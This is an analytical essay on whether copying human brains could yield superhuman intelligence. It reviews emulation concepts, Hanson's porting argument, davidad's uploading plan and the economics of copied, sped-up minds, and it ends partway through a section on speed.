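# Copying the best human minds as a route to superhuman intelligence

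## What it means to copy a mind, and what the argument claims

Whole brain emulation would use a computer program to reproduce the working of one particular brain closely enough to think and behave as that brain does. Popular writers usually call it uploading. The neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, according to *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or a mouse brain.

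Some writers on the future of intelligence see copying a brain as a shortcut to superhuman intelligence. No one understands thinking well enough to design a thinking system from scratch, but a program that copied a brain part by part would think as the brain does, even if its makers couldn't explain why. They could then duplicate it, run it faster, and set a thousand copies to work on one problem. If the original was an outstanding physicist, the copies together might outthink any human being or institution. People have long disputed whether they would, and whether a brain can be copied this way at all. Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from a few terms that people use loosely.

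### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Neurons do most of the brain's signalling. A neuron receives signals through its branches (dendrites), and when enough of them arrive close together, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down an outgoing fibre (the axon). The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a spike typically releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, over anything from minutes to years, through processes called the brain's learning rules. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole groups of neurons behave at once. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse's has about 70 million, and a fruit fly's has about 140,000. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300.

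A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. To make one, researchers fix the brain chemically, set it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука clearly explains what the map contains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), whose title means "Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?". The map shows which cells touch each other and how many times. It does not record how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes as the animal learns, or how a neuromodulator would affect the circuit. Anyone who wants to simulate the brain from the map has to supply this missing information. The Berkeley team that built a well-known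 fly model in 2024 estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the threshold of each cell.

### Simulation and emulation

In computing, an emulator lets one machine run another's software by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the Oxford report that set most of the field's vocabulary, applied the term to brains. In its usage, a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

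Sandberg and Bostrom also define this formally. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f as it receives inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rule F simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this would disqualify any model of a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system a tiny initial error grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy will then do something that the original might well have done.

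Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulating a mind from imitating it, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood episode missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would recall the episode or report that it couldn't.

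A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being a copy of anyone's brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University, in which researchers modeled all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, or about ten hours of computing. But the team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and had cut the number of synapses per neuron to between a fifth and a tenth of the real figure.

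The newer phrase "digital twin" needs similar care, because it is used for models that would not copy a brain synapse by synapse. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on brain data that scientists will collect over five years. Researchers at Warwick, in a review summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, reserve the phrase for a model of one living person that is updated with new measurements. They expect such models to combine sparse microscopic maps with statistics and MRI.

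### A scan, models of the parts, and a computer

Emulating a brain requires three things. The first is a scan fine enough to capture whatever matters. The second is a way to turn the scan into software, which requires a mathematical model of each kind of component and a method for reading that component's settings off the images. The third is a computer big enough to run the software, along with at least a rough simulated body and surroundings, because a brain without inputs is of little use. Zanichelli and colleagues add recording activity in living brains as a separate capability, because anatomy alone leaves many of the models' settings undetermined.

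Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail that the scan might need. Each level from the fourth to the tenth includes everything in the level listed above it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the wiring between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neurons, with changing synapses |
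| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression |
| 8–9 | The states of protein complexes and their places in the cell |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Each level further down the table requires much more computing power but less understanding, since basic mechanics is much better understood than the function of a cortical area. In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the report, the invited experts generally put the required level at 4 to 6, with scanning at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants hoped that a coarser level would be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need level 8 or 9.

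The poll's respondents were guessing about what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour is insensitive to its small-scale details. Engineers can predict how a laser behaves without following every atom in it because lasers have this property, which turbulent fluids lack. If brains have it, a modeller can ignore the details below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it at every level. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary as a central unresolved question.

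### Three things "understanding" can mean

People who disagree about whether we can copy a brain without understanding it are often thinking of different kinds of knowledge.

Component-level understanding is knowledge of how neurons and synapses respond and change, such as how much current makes a given type of cell fire or how a synapse strengthens after repeated use. Someone could know all of this without knowing how neurons and synapses work together to produce a thought.

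Reverse engineering means working out the algorithms that a brain carries out. The roboticist Hans Moravec gives an example in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*. The retina sends signals to the brain along a million fibres, each carrying about ten results a second on features such as spots, lines and motion in a small patch of the image. Computer vision programs need at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of about a billion instructions per second. Moravec multiplied this by 10,000 to estimate 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. For this estimate, he needed to know what the retina computes, but not how its cells do it.

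A theory of intelligence would be enough to design a thinking system without a brain to work from. Knowing the retina's algorithm, or a hundred like it, doesn't provide such a theory.

The case for emulation is that understanding the brain's components should be nearly enough to copy it. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a copyist needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which their states change from moment to moment. If rhythmic firing across the cortex matters for thought, a correct model of the parts will produce the rhythm without anyone having programmed it in. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to moving old software onto a new machine without knowing how the software works. But Sandberg and Bostrom add a qualification that enthusiasts tend to omit. "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", they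 write, because researchers need theories to tell them which data to collect, and need some grasp of higher-level behaviour to test whether a model is right. Hardly anyone claims that emulation requires no reverse engineering, so the disagreement is about how much it requires.

### The argument in five premises

Put as explicitly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Engineers can copy a brain from component-level understanding, with little beyond it.
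2. They can choose exceptional people as the originals.
3. They can multiply the copies, run them faster than living brains, and combine them into working groups.
4. The result would outperform any human being and any human group.
5. All this is easier than designing artificial intelligence, or will happen sooner.

Most opposition to Premise 1 comes from people who doubt that anyone can pick out the relevant details, or check a copy, without first learning what the circuits do. The physicist Richard Jones raises a related objection, arguing that a copy would need molecular detail and that the project is therefore infeasible. His view appears in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Attempts to copy the nervous systems of worms and flies are the nearest thing to a test of the premise.

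The choice of originals (premise 2) is limited by the methods that resolve synapses. These work on dead, chemically fixed tissue, so the exceptional person must either have died in the right circumstances or agree to die. The copy must also keep what made the person exceptional. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of typically human behaviour and learning from an emulation of an individual, which retains most of that person's memories and skills. The argument requires an emulation of an individual, and one that can keep learning. The companion website to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists minimum requirements for an emulation that include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and a diversity of cell types, but it doesn't list synapses that change. A model could meet these requirements and still be a frozen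 emulation, which would be a poor researcher because it could react but not learn anything new.

Duplicating software is cheap, so objections to premise 3 are mostly about the price of the machines. Kevin Kelly argues on his website, The Technium, that cost will constrain any emulation of human thinking in other media. He also disputes premise 4, arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension along which one mind could simply surpass another. According to Foresight Institute's *More thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, the philosopher David Chalmers dismissed emulation as a path to superintelligence because it produces only a human brain's worth of intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of doggy life, would ever arrive at a human insight. The objection to premise 5 is based on the record of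 AI systems built without copying a brain.

The premises are not equally important. If premise 1 is false, there is nothing to multiply. If premise 2 is false, many fast, competent but unexceptional people might still be enough for premise 4. If only premise 5 is false, emulation is still possible but arrives after another kind of superhuman machine.

The argument concerns what the copies could do, so it doesn't depend on whether a copy would be conscious or the same person as the original, though a volunteer would have every reason to care about both. Sandberg and Bostrom give consciousness and personal identity their own success criteria, separate from the criterion that an emulation can do all the tasks of a normal human job. They note that the job criterion doesn't seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption.

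### Where the idea came from

In 1929 J. D. Bernal imagined gradually replacing brain tissue with artificial parts, and novelists wrote about stored and copied minds from the 1950s. The best-known technical version of the idea is in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). In his scenario, which *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* retells, a robot surgeon operates on a conscious patient. It monitors a layer of brain cells, sets up a program that reproduces their activity, removes the cells and moves on to the next layer. Moravec did not think this would come before AI. He expected machines with superb intellects by about 2030, and in *Dualism Through Reductionism* he presents the operation as a way for people to avoid being left behind by them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, did not include emulation among his routes to superhuman intelligence in 1993. But he distinguished the "weak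 superhumanity" of a human-equivalent mind running fast from a "strong" kind that would be more than a fast human mind, and the later debate relies on this distinction. He also remarked that building up from ourselves ought to be easier than first working out what we are, though he was talking about linking people to computers.

In 1994, the economist Robin Hanson combined copying, multiplication and speed with the claim about timing. He asked what would happen if scientists learned to model small brain units while AI remained too hard. His answer was mainly economic: the population of copies would explode and wages would fall. The Oxford workshop and Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap then turned the scenario into a list of technical requirements. They also argued that emulation should be taken seriously alongside AI because it has a well-defined goal, while AI researchers had no clear way to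 measure how far they were from success. Zanichelli and colleagues returned to the list in 2025 and found substantial progress on small animals, but comprehensive emulation of mice and humans was still at the proof-of-concept stage. They estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

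## The case that a brain can be copied without a theory of intelligence

The usual argument for premise 1, that engineers can copy a brain from component-level understanding, is an analogy with programming. A company that wants an old program's abilities on a new computer can pay someone to write a new program, but the writer will have to understand what the old one does. Or the company can port the old program, which means moving it to the new machine mostly unchanged. "One can port software without understanding it", Hanson wrote in 1994, if one understands the program's language. He compared designing an AI to writing a new program, and copying a brain to porting an old one.

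### Running an old program on a new machine

Hanson later made the comparison more exact in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. One way to keep an old program's abilities is to watch it run, guess how it works, and write a new program that works the same way. Another is to write an emulator and run the old program on it.

Suppose a firm's payroll program from the 1970s survives only as a long list of numbers on a tape. The old computer is gone, but the firm still has the manual for its processor. According to the manual, the number 12 might mean "add the contents of the next memory cell to the running total", and 40 might mean "if the total is zero, jump to another place in the list". A programmer can use these rules to write an emulator, setting aside part of a new computer's memory to stand for the old computer's memory and running total.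 The emulator reads the first number, changes the stored values as the rule for that number requires, and goes on to the next number. After millions of steps, it prints the payslips. The programmer may know nothing about wages or tax. If the payroll program contains an overtime rule that everyone at the firm has forgotten, the emulator will apply that rule too.

For a brain, the counterpart of the manual is an understanding of its components. The "language" in Hanson's argument corresponds to the rules that each type of neuron and synapse follows.

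| Old computer | Brain |
|---|---|
| The manual, with a rule for each instruction | How each type of neuron and synapse responds and changes |
| The numbers on the tape | One person's connections, synapse strengths and other settings |
| Copying the tape | Scanning the brain |
| Keyboard and printer | Senses and muscles, or a simulated body |
| Knowledge of payroll | A theory of intelligence |

The emulator's author does not need the last row. Hanson told Horgan that an emulation would require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. None of these was good enough yet, but he thought all three probably would be within roughly a century.

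Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that explanation is a matter of degree. People understand a great deal about eyes, ears and other organs that exchange signals with the brain, and have built working replacements for many of them without understanding everything about them. These replacements give his argument only limited support, because they rely on a living brain to make up for their faults, and an emulation would not have one. A cochlear implant, for example, sends the brain a crude signal, which the brain learns to make sense of over months.

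Hanson also argued that a "good enough" model should exist for each small unit of a brain, such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, "though it may be hard to find". Ordinary physics is local, so each unit responds only to what reaches it, and a small unit has a limited number of states that matter. Brains are also stable against small disturbances, so small errors in the model of each unit shouldn't seriously disrupt the behaviour of the whole.

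Stability is the weakest of these three supports. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so a tiny disturbance can sometimes grow into a difference in behaviour. I don't think this defeats the case, since a person who decides a close question differently on another day is still the same thinker. But not all errors are small and random, and if every unit's model is wrong in the same direction, the errors may add up. Hanson himself expected many early attempts to fail on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, and thought the resulting minds might go mad.

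### Nonorganicism

In Sandberg and Bostrom's version of the argument, a copyist needs to understand only the brain's parts and how they interact. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, made this a key assumption of the approach and called it "nonorganicism", meaning the rejection of organicism, the view that the parts of a living thing make sense only in light of the whole.

Nonorganicism means that knowledge of the parts would be enough, but leaves open whether anyone can get that knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom list that as a separate assumption, "component tractability". They also assume that a computer can reproduce whatever in brain activity affects behaviour, that the required level of detail exists (scale separation), and that a practical computer can work at that level. Some of these assumptions could be true while others are false. If thinking depended on the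 position of every molecule, for example, nonorganicism might still be true, but scanning a brain in enough detail to copy it would be impossible.

Emulation has a well-defined goal, and Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* sets out a series of success criteria for measuring progress towards it. The first criteria are an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan. The next is a database that combines them, followed by a running model that shows basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. Normal human behaviour and the memories and skills of one person come after that. Researchers can estimate the scanning, storage and computing needed for each level of detail and compare these with trends in technology. Sandberg later used a model of this kind to estimate a 50% chance of emulation by 2064.

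The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, objects that the goal is less clear than this suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom want a model with all the brain's "relevant properties", and nobody knows which properties those are. If the connectome is enough, the remaining work is very hard engineering. If chemical details inside and around the cells matter too, the work will take much longer, and he points out that testosterone plainly affects behaviour. Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replied that the point was not new. He wrote that in three decades of discussion nearly everyone had expected the wiring to be insufficient, and everyone had accepted that more detail means more work and a later date.

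Hanson is right that Mandelbaum's point doesn't refute emulation, but it does weaken the claim about measurement. Researchers can measure how many cubic millimetres of brain they have scanned, but they can't say what fraction of the job that is until they know what the scan has to record.

### The dispute of 2011

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the whole idea in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were arguing against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that machine intelligence would bring about a "singularity", a break in human history, around 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because superhuman machines also need smarter software, and writing it requires first understanding human cognition scientifically. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the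 complexity brake, meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need. *The Complexity Brake*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes a passage in which they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where they say evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

Allen and Greaves had considered copying. AI Impacts' outline of their argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists duplicating brains as one of three ways to get the software, along with understanding the brain and building an equivalent from scratch. They thought the same brake would slow duplication. For example, they argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the modeller also has to know how the parts work together (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching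 the Singularity*).

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because its design comes from the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain, and concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. But he wanted to reverse-engineer the brain by studying its modules and using their methods in AI, not to simulate it from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. Kurzweil and Allen therefore agreed that understanding was necessary but disagreed about how long it would take.

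The writer Lincoln Cannon defended copying without understanding in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that scanners let people model systems they don't understand, and that the resolution of brain scans was improving exponentially. If that continued, people would be able to simulate human brains this century, unless experts had underestimated the brain's essential complexity by many orders of magnitude. If thinking depends on the brain's pattern and not its material, a sufficiently detailed simulation would really think.

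Cannon accepted Allen's point that a model needs the brain's activity over time as well as its structure, but he saw no reason why scanners shouldn't improve at recording activity too, and mentioned functional MRI. Functional MRI was a poor example because it tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds, in blocks of tissue that typically contain many thousands of neurons, so it can't show how one synapse affects one cell. His general point still holds, because other instruments do record single cells. The bird is also a weaker objection than it looks, because a modeller who has the anatomy, the material properties of every feather and muscle, and the laws of airflow can simulate flight without a theory of flying. Allen and Greaves are right that the anatomy alone isn't enough, but this shows that a copyist needs rules for how the parts behave as well as a map of them, which Hanson had already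 accepted in 1994.

### davidad's plan for fast uploading

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, has proposed a way to get both the map and the rules. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He defended it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and a user of the forum LessWrong called jacobjacob.

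He argues from reaction times that a copy can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can't diffuse much farther than the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else involved must be electrical, and voltage differences in living tissue occur only across membranes. A copy therefore needs the membranes and synapses, but can leave out things like gene regulation and the scaffolding inside cells.

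Besides the shapes of the membranes, the scan would have to measure how densely each kind of membrane protein is packed all over each neuron. These proteins turn chemical signals into electrical ones and shape each spike, and davidad guessed that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter. He proposed giving each protein a fluorescent label and using expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can pick out very small structures. Nobody could yet label enough proteins at once, but technicians might repeatedly wash out one set of labels and apply another, or combine several colours into one label like a barcode. He thought this step was the most likely to stop the project.

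He would use brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish, to learn the rules. A team would record a living organoid's activity, then slice it, scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan predicted the recording. With enough examples, a machine-learning system could learn to turn a labelled scan into the equations that govern the tissue's activity. This goes further than Hanson's argument, in which the porter has to understand the language, because davidad's team would train a program to translate it.

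The cost of scanning a brain depends on the volume of tissue. A human brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimetres, or about 1.9 cubic metres once swollen elevenfold in each direction. One microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres per second, so the scan would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds. Finishing in ten years would require some 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion, excluding research and staff. If a synapse's size and a cell's shape turned out to predict the protein densities, intense X-rays from particle accelerators could scan the brain with about $3 billion of equipment. But someone would first have to measure the proteins to find out whether size and shape predict them.

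Several participants and commenters doubted the argument from reaction times because it covers only what a brain does in a second or so, and much of what matters takes longer. One commenter cited the worm *C. elegans*, which learns a new preferred temperature through changes inside a neuron that require new proteins and take several hours. Thiergart pointed to glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which affect how synapses change. davidad gave about a 30% chance that glia would be a blocker and about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would be. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded with eight examples of why he was pessimistic about uploading without reverse engineering.

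In the comments, davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be frozen emulations, unable to learn or form memories. He didn't know whether they would still be useful. That might depend on whether people can split a hard problem into pieces small enough for a mind that can't learn. jacobjacob suspected that a mathematics olympiad medallist copied just before the exam would still do well in it. Another commenter replied that the medallist had done most of the figuring out during months of practice, which a frozen copy could never repeat in a new subject. By then davidad had stopped pursuing uploading, partly because he didn't think even an upload that could learn would be enough to protect the world from AI.

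### Nobody has the manual

Someone writing an emulator has a complete specification of the old machine because engineers designed the machine to meet one. The list of instructions is short, each instruction does exactly one thing, and every processor of that model follows the same rules. Nobody designed the neuron, so nobody wrote its specification. A critic in The New Atlantis raised this problem by asking what instruction set the mind's program is written in.

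Computers are also unusually easy to emulate. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that an emulator can ignore the currents in the original machine's circuits because engineers kept the machine's logic separate from them. Where this separation fails, as in their example of an old analogue video effect, the emulator may need a detailed simulation of the electronics. Brains may lack this separation too, and so may also need to be simulated in detail.

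Hanson's supporters can reply that some emulators were built without a good manual. Hobbyists who emulate old game consoles have often had to work out undocumented behaviour by running test programs on the original hardware, and they didn't need a theory of the games. Neuroscientists test living cells in a similar way, and davidad's organoids would let them do it on a large scale. But neurons are harder to test, because their responses vary from one trial to the next and the test itself may change the cell, whereas a console usually does the same thing every time and a hobbyist can load any test program into it. Sandberg worried that researchers on davidad's project would keep adjusting a model's many settings until it fitted the data, and that the good fit would hide how bad the model was.

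As a partial check, he suggested that researchers take an artificial network whose computation they already know, disguise it as biological tissue, generate fake scans of it, and see whether their software can recover the network. This would test how well they can read a scan, but not the rules for real neurons, because the researchers would have supplied the rules themselves.

The payroll firm can also copy its tape today and look for the manual next year, because it knows the tape holds nothing but numbers. A brain scanner, however, records only the properties its builders chose to measure. If they learn later that they needed the density of one more protein, the tissue may no longer be fit to measure. They therefore need to know much of the language before they scan the person they want to copy.

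In a mailing-list exchange about his book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of emulations, Hanson (2016, *Critical take on The Age of Em*) likened the brain to decades-old "spaghetti object code". Object code is the bare instructions that a machine runs, which a compiler produces from human-readable source code. Given dozens of old financial programs in that form, he wrote, a programmer would find it very hard to work out a general financial system from them, but far easier to run them. He was answering Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought that emulations would be easy to clean up and modify because the brain is modular and grows from a small number of principles, much as Kurzweil had argued from the genome. Hanson replied that nobody knows whether either claim about the brain is true.

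If Hanson is right, copying a brain is more promising than reverse engineering it, but the copies will be hard to improve. Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* reaches the same conclusion and calls the method "Blind Replication". People can copy an existing device by copying its parts and their arrangement, but they can't change it reliably without knowing how each change will affect the rest. An emulation could still experiment by altering a copy of itself and seeing what happened. The essay also concedes that today's models of the brain's components may not be good enough.

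That concession applies to Hanson's comparison too. Object code is easy to run with the right processor or the right manual, but without either it is a list of meaningless numbers. Hanson gives a good reason to think that rewriting the brain would be hard, but this doesn't make running it easy, and both may be beyond us for a long time. In the same exchange, he told Smigrodzki that nobody knows whether all parts of the brain are written in the same "language". This was a fair reply, but it also makes Hanson's own project harder, because if different regions follow different rules, a copyist needs a separate manual for each.

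Supporters now want to find out by experiment how much biological detail a brain model needs. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity” tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a computer couldn't simulate an individual brain so well that it behaved just like the original, and they propose functional tests to decide how much detail is enough. This is a sensible way to replace guesses with evidence. But to write a functional test for a circuit, someone has to know what the circuit does, which is part of the functional understanding that Sandberg and Bostrom had already conceded a copyist would need.

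## The case that duplicated, faster and combined minds would be superhuman

Suppose the functional tests succeed, and engineers have a copy of one person that behaves as that person would and can still learn. They have added one human-level thinker, at great expense. People who expect something superhuman to follow do so because, once a mind is software, engineers can choose the best original, make any number of copies, run them fast and pool what they know.

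Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, worked through these steps in detail. He predicts an economy in which copies of outstanding people, called "ems" (short for emulations), do most of the work. The ems are recognisably human rather than a new kind of mind, and they keep the habits and style of the people they came from. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* goes further, concluding from the same book that if people can copy an uploaded brain and speed it up, a single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and humanity would be unlikely to keep up.

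### Choosing whom to copy

Employers today must outbid each other for the world's best contract lawyer, so most settle for someone less skilled. Copying would remove this scarcity. According to a passage on Econlib, apparently from Hanson's book, the most skilled ems could be as plentiful as any other kind, so being cleverer than other ems would earn almost no extra pay. Employers would then have no reason to hire the thousandth-best lawyer, because the best would cost about the same.

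Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He thinks ems would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

A tiny difference in ability could decide whose mind is copied most. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine a worker who is a tenth of a percent better than the next best in his field and is willing to be copied without limit. Every employer might choose him, and in a large profession he could end up with millions of times as many copies as his nearest rival. An early start could matter as much as talent. In 1994 Hanson argued that if scanning a brain costs far more than copying the result, the first few dozen uploads would have more experience, lower costs and a better-known record than latecomers. Billions of copies of them might then fill almost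 all the jobs. In his later book he added that ems (uploaded minds) would know each big clan of copies by a single name, such as "John", and would discriminate against rarer clans.

These reasons support a small number of originals, but they don't all favour the best thinkers. An early upload with a good record could keep out a more gifted person who came later. Hanson also expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers, so the candidates would be whichever eminent people accepted losing their brains, not the best of several billion. In 1994 he suggested that many early uploads might instead be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or heads were frozen after death in the hope of revival. He expects later scans to favour young people, who can still learn more.

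Willingness matters too, because an upload who refuses to work for low pay or dislikes being copied will leave few copies. Much of Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that ems, as copies of people, will behave as people usually do in the same situation. In a review for Econlib, Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, objected that Hanson also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, knowledge of typical people would be a poor guide to ems, and most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

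Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that ems might well be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than today's workers, but that workers have already varied a lot in these ways throughout history. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He thought the best comparison for ems was the few hundred most productive people alive. Threats of pain don't motivate those people, and he doubted that torture would make them more productive in the long run.

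In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan answered that research on motivation deals with workers who are free to quit. Stalin's leading nuclear scientists could not quit, and they produced a bomb quickly while fearing execution. Threats work badly when a master can't tell how much a slave can do, but an em's owner would have records of many other copies of the same person. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan offered a simpler reason to expect docility: owners of docile slaves save the cost of frightening them.

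Hanson and Caplan tried to settle how much of the book depended on this. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan judged them 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% based on the details Caplan gave, and attributed half of that to Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like, with no human personality and no disagreements. Hanson also repeated that the first scans would be destructive, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will.

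Caplan is right that the forecast depends on which people get copied. He is also right, in a remark Hanson quotes in *My Questions For Bryan*, that no standard academic theory predicts the choice. But the Soviet nuclear scientists he cites are an odd example of selection for docility, because the state needed them for their physics. Someone who wants discoveries from emulations would also need to copy people with scientific ability. Neither economist offered much evidence on whether a person can be both unusually obedient and unusually original.

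### Training one copy and then copying the training

Every human surgeon has to go through medical school, but a single emulation could do the studying and then be copied. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the example of training one emulation to be a good lawyer and then copying it to get a billion good lawyers.

He also explained that, in a competitive market, copying would push the wage for a job down to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If a specialist trained for ten years and then worked as 1,000 copies, each copy would have to earn back less than four days' worth of training. It would then make sense to train ems for specialities so demanding that no human could finish learning them in time to have a career.

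Employers could also take more risks in training. According to Hanson, they would want trainees to vary widely in quality, even though they would want workers of consistent quality. If a hundred copies learn a subject in a hundred different ways and 99 learn it badly, the employer can copy only the one that did well. A school can't do this because it has to teach all its pupils.

Saving and restarting a mind would also help with everyday work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that human productivity varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and stops during sleep. Engineers could regularly save an emulation's state and identify the one in which it worked best. For each short task, they would start a copy from that state, let it do the task, and then delete the copy. If the task required new information, a copy would study it first,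 and the engineers would save that copy's state as the starting point for others. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

Hanson calls copies of this kind "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen uses three times as much hardware per working hour as a copy that works for eight hours and ends. A spur's owner could also let it retire to a very slow life, which would cost little. Hanson supposes that most ems would regard a spur's ending as something they had chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. Shulman notes that philosophers are divided on a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In one survey, more than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person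 dies.

A spur can check a proof, draft a contract or try one approach to a calculation and report the answer. But whatever it learned along the way disappears with it, except for what it wrote down, and Hanson counts this lost learning as a drawback that comes with the saving. Much of a researcher's skill, such as a sense of which approaches tend to fail, never gets written down. A laboratory would therefore need some long-lived copies as well, and its progress would depend on how well they could learn from the reports of all the others. Spurs also make a frozen emulation look more useful, since it could do many of the short tasks, though it could not do the studying that Shulman's longer jobs require.

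### A year of thought in a month

Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. An emulation running at twelve times human speed would do a year of thinking in a month. In that month, an emulated mathematician could spend a year on one problem, or an emulated programmer could write a large system, discover that the design was wrong, and write it again. Hanson expects a typical speed of about a thousand times human speed, which would fit about 2.7 years of thinking into every calendar day. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* argues that an emulation with years to work out a problem will always beat a human with a day.

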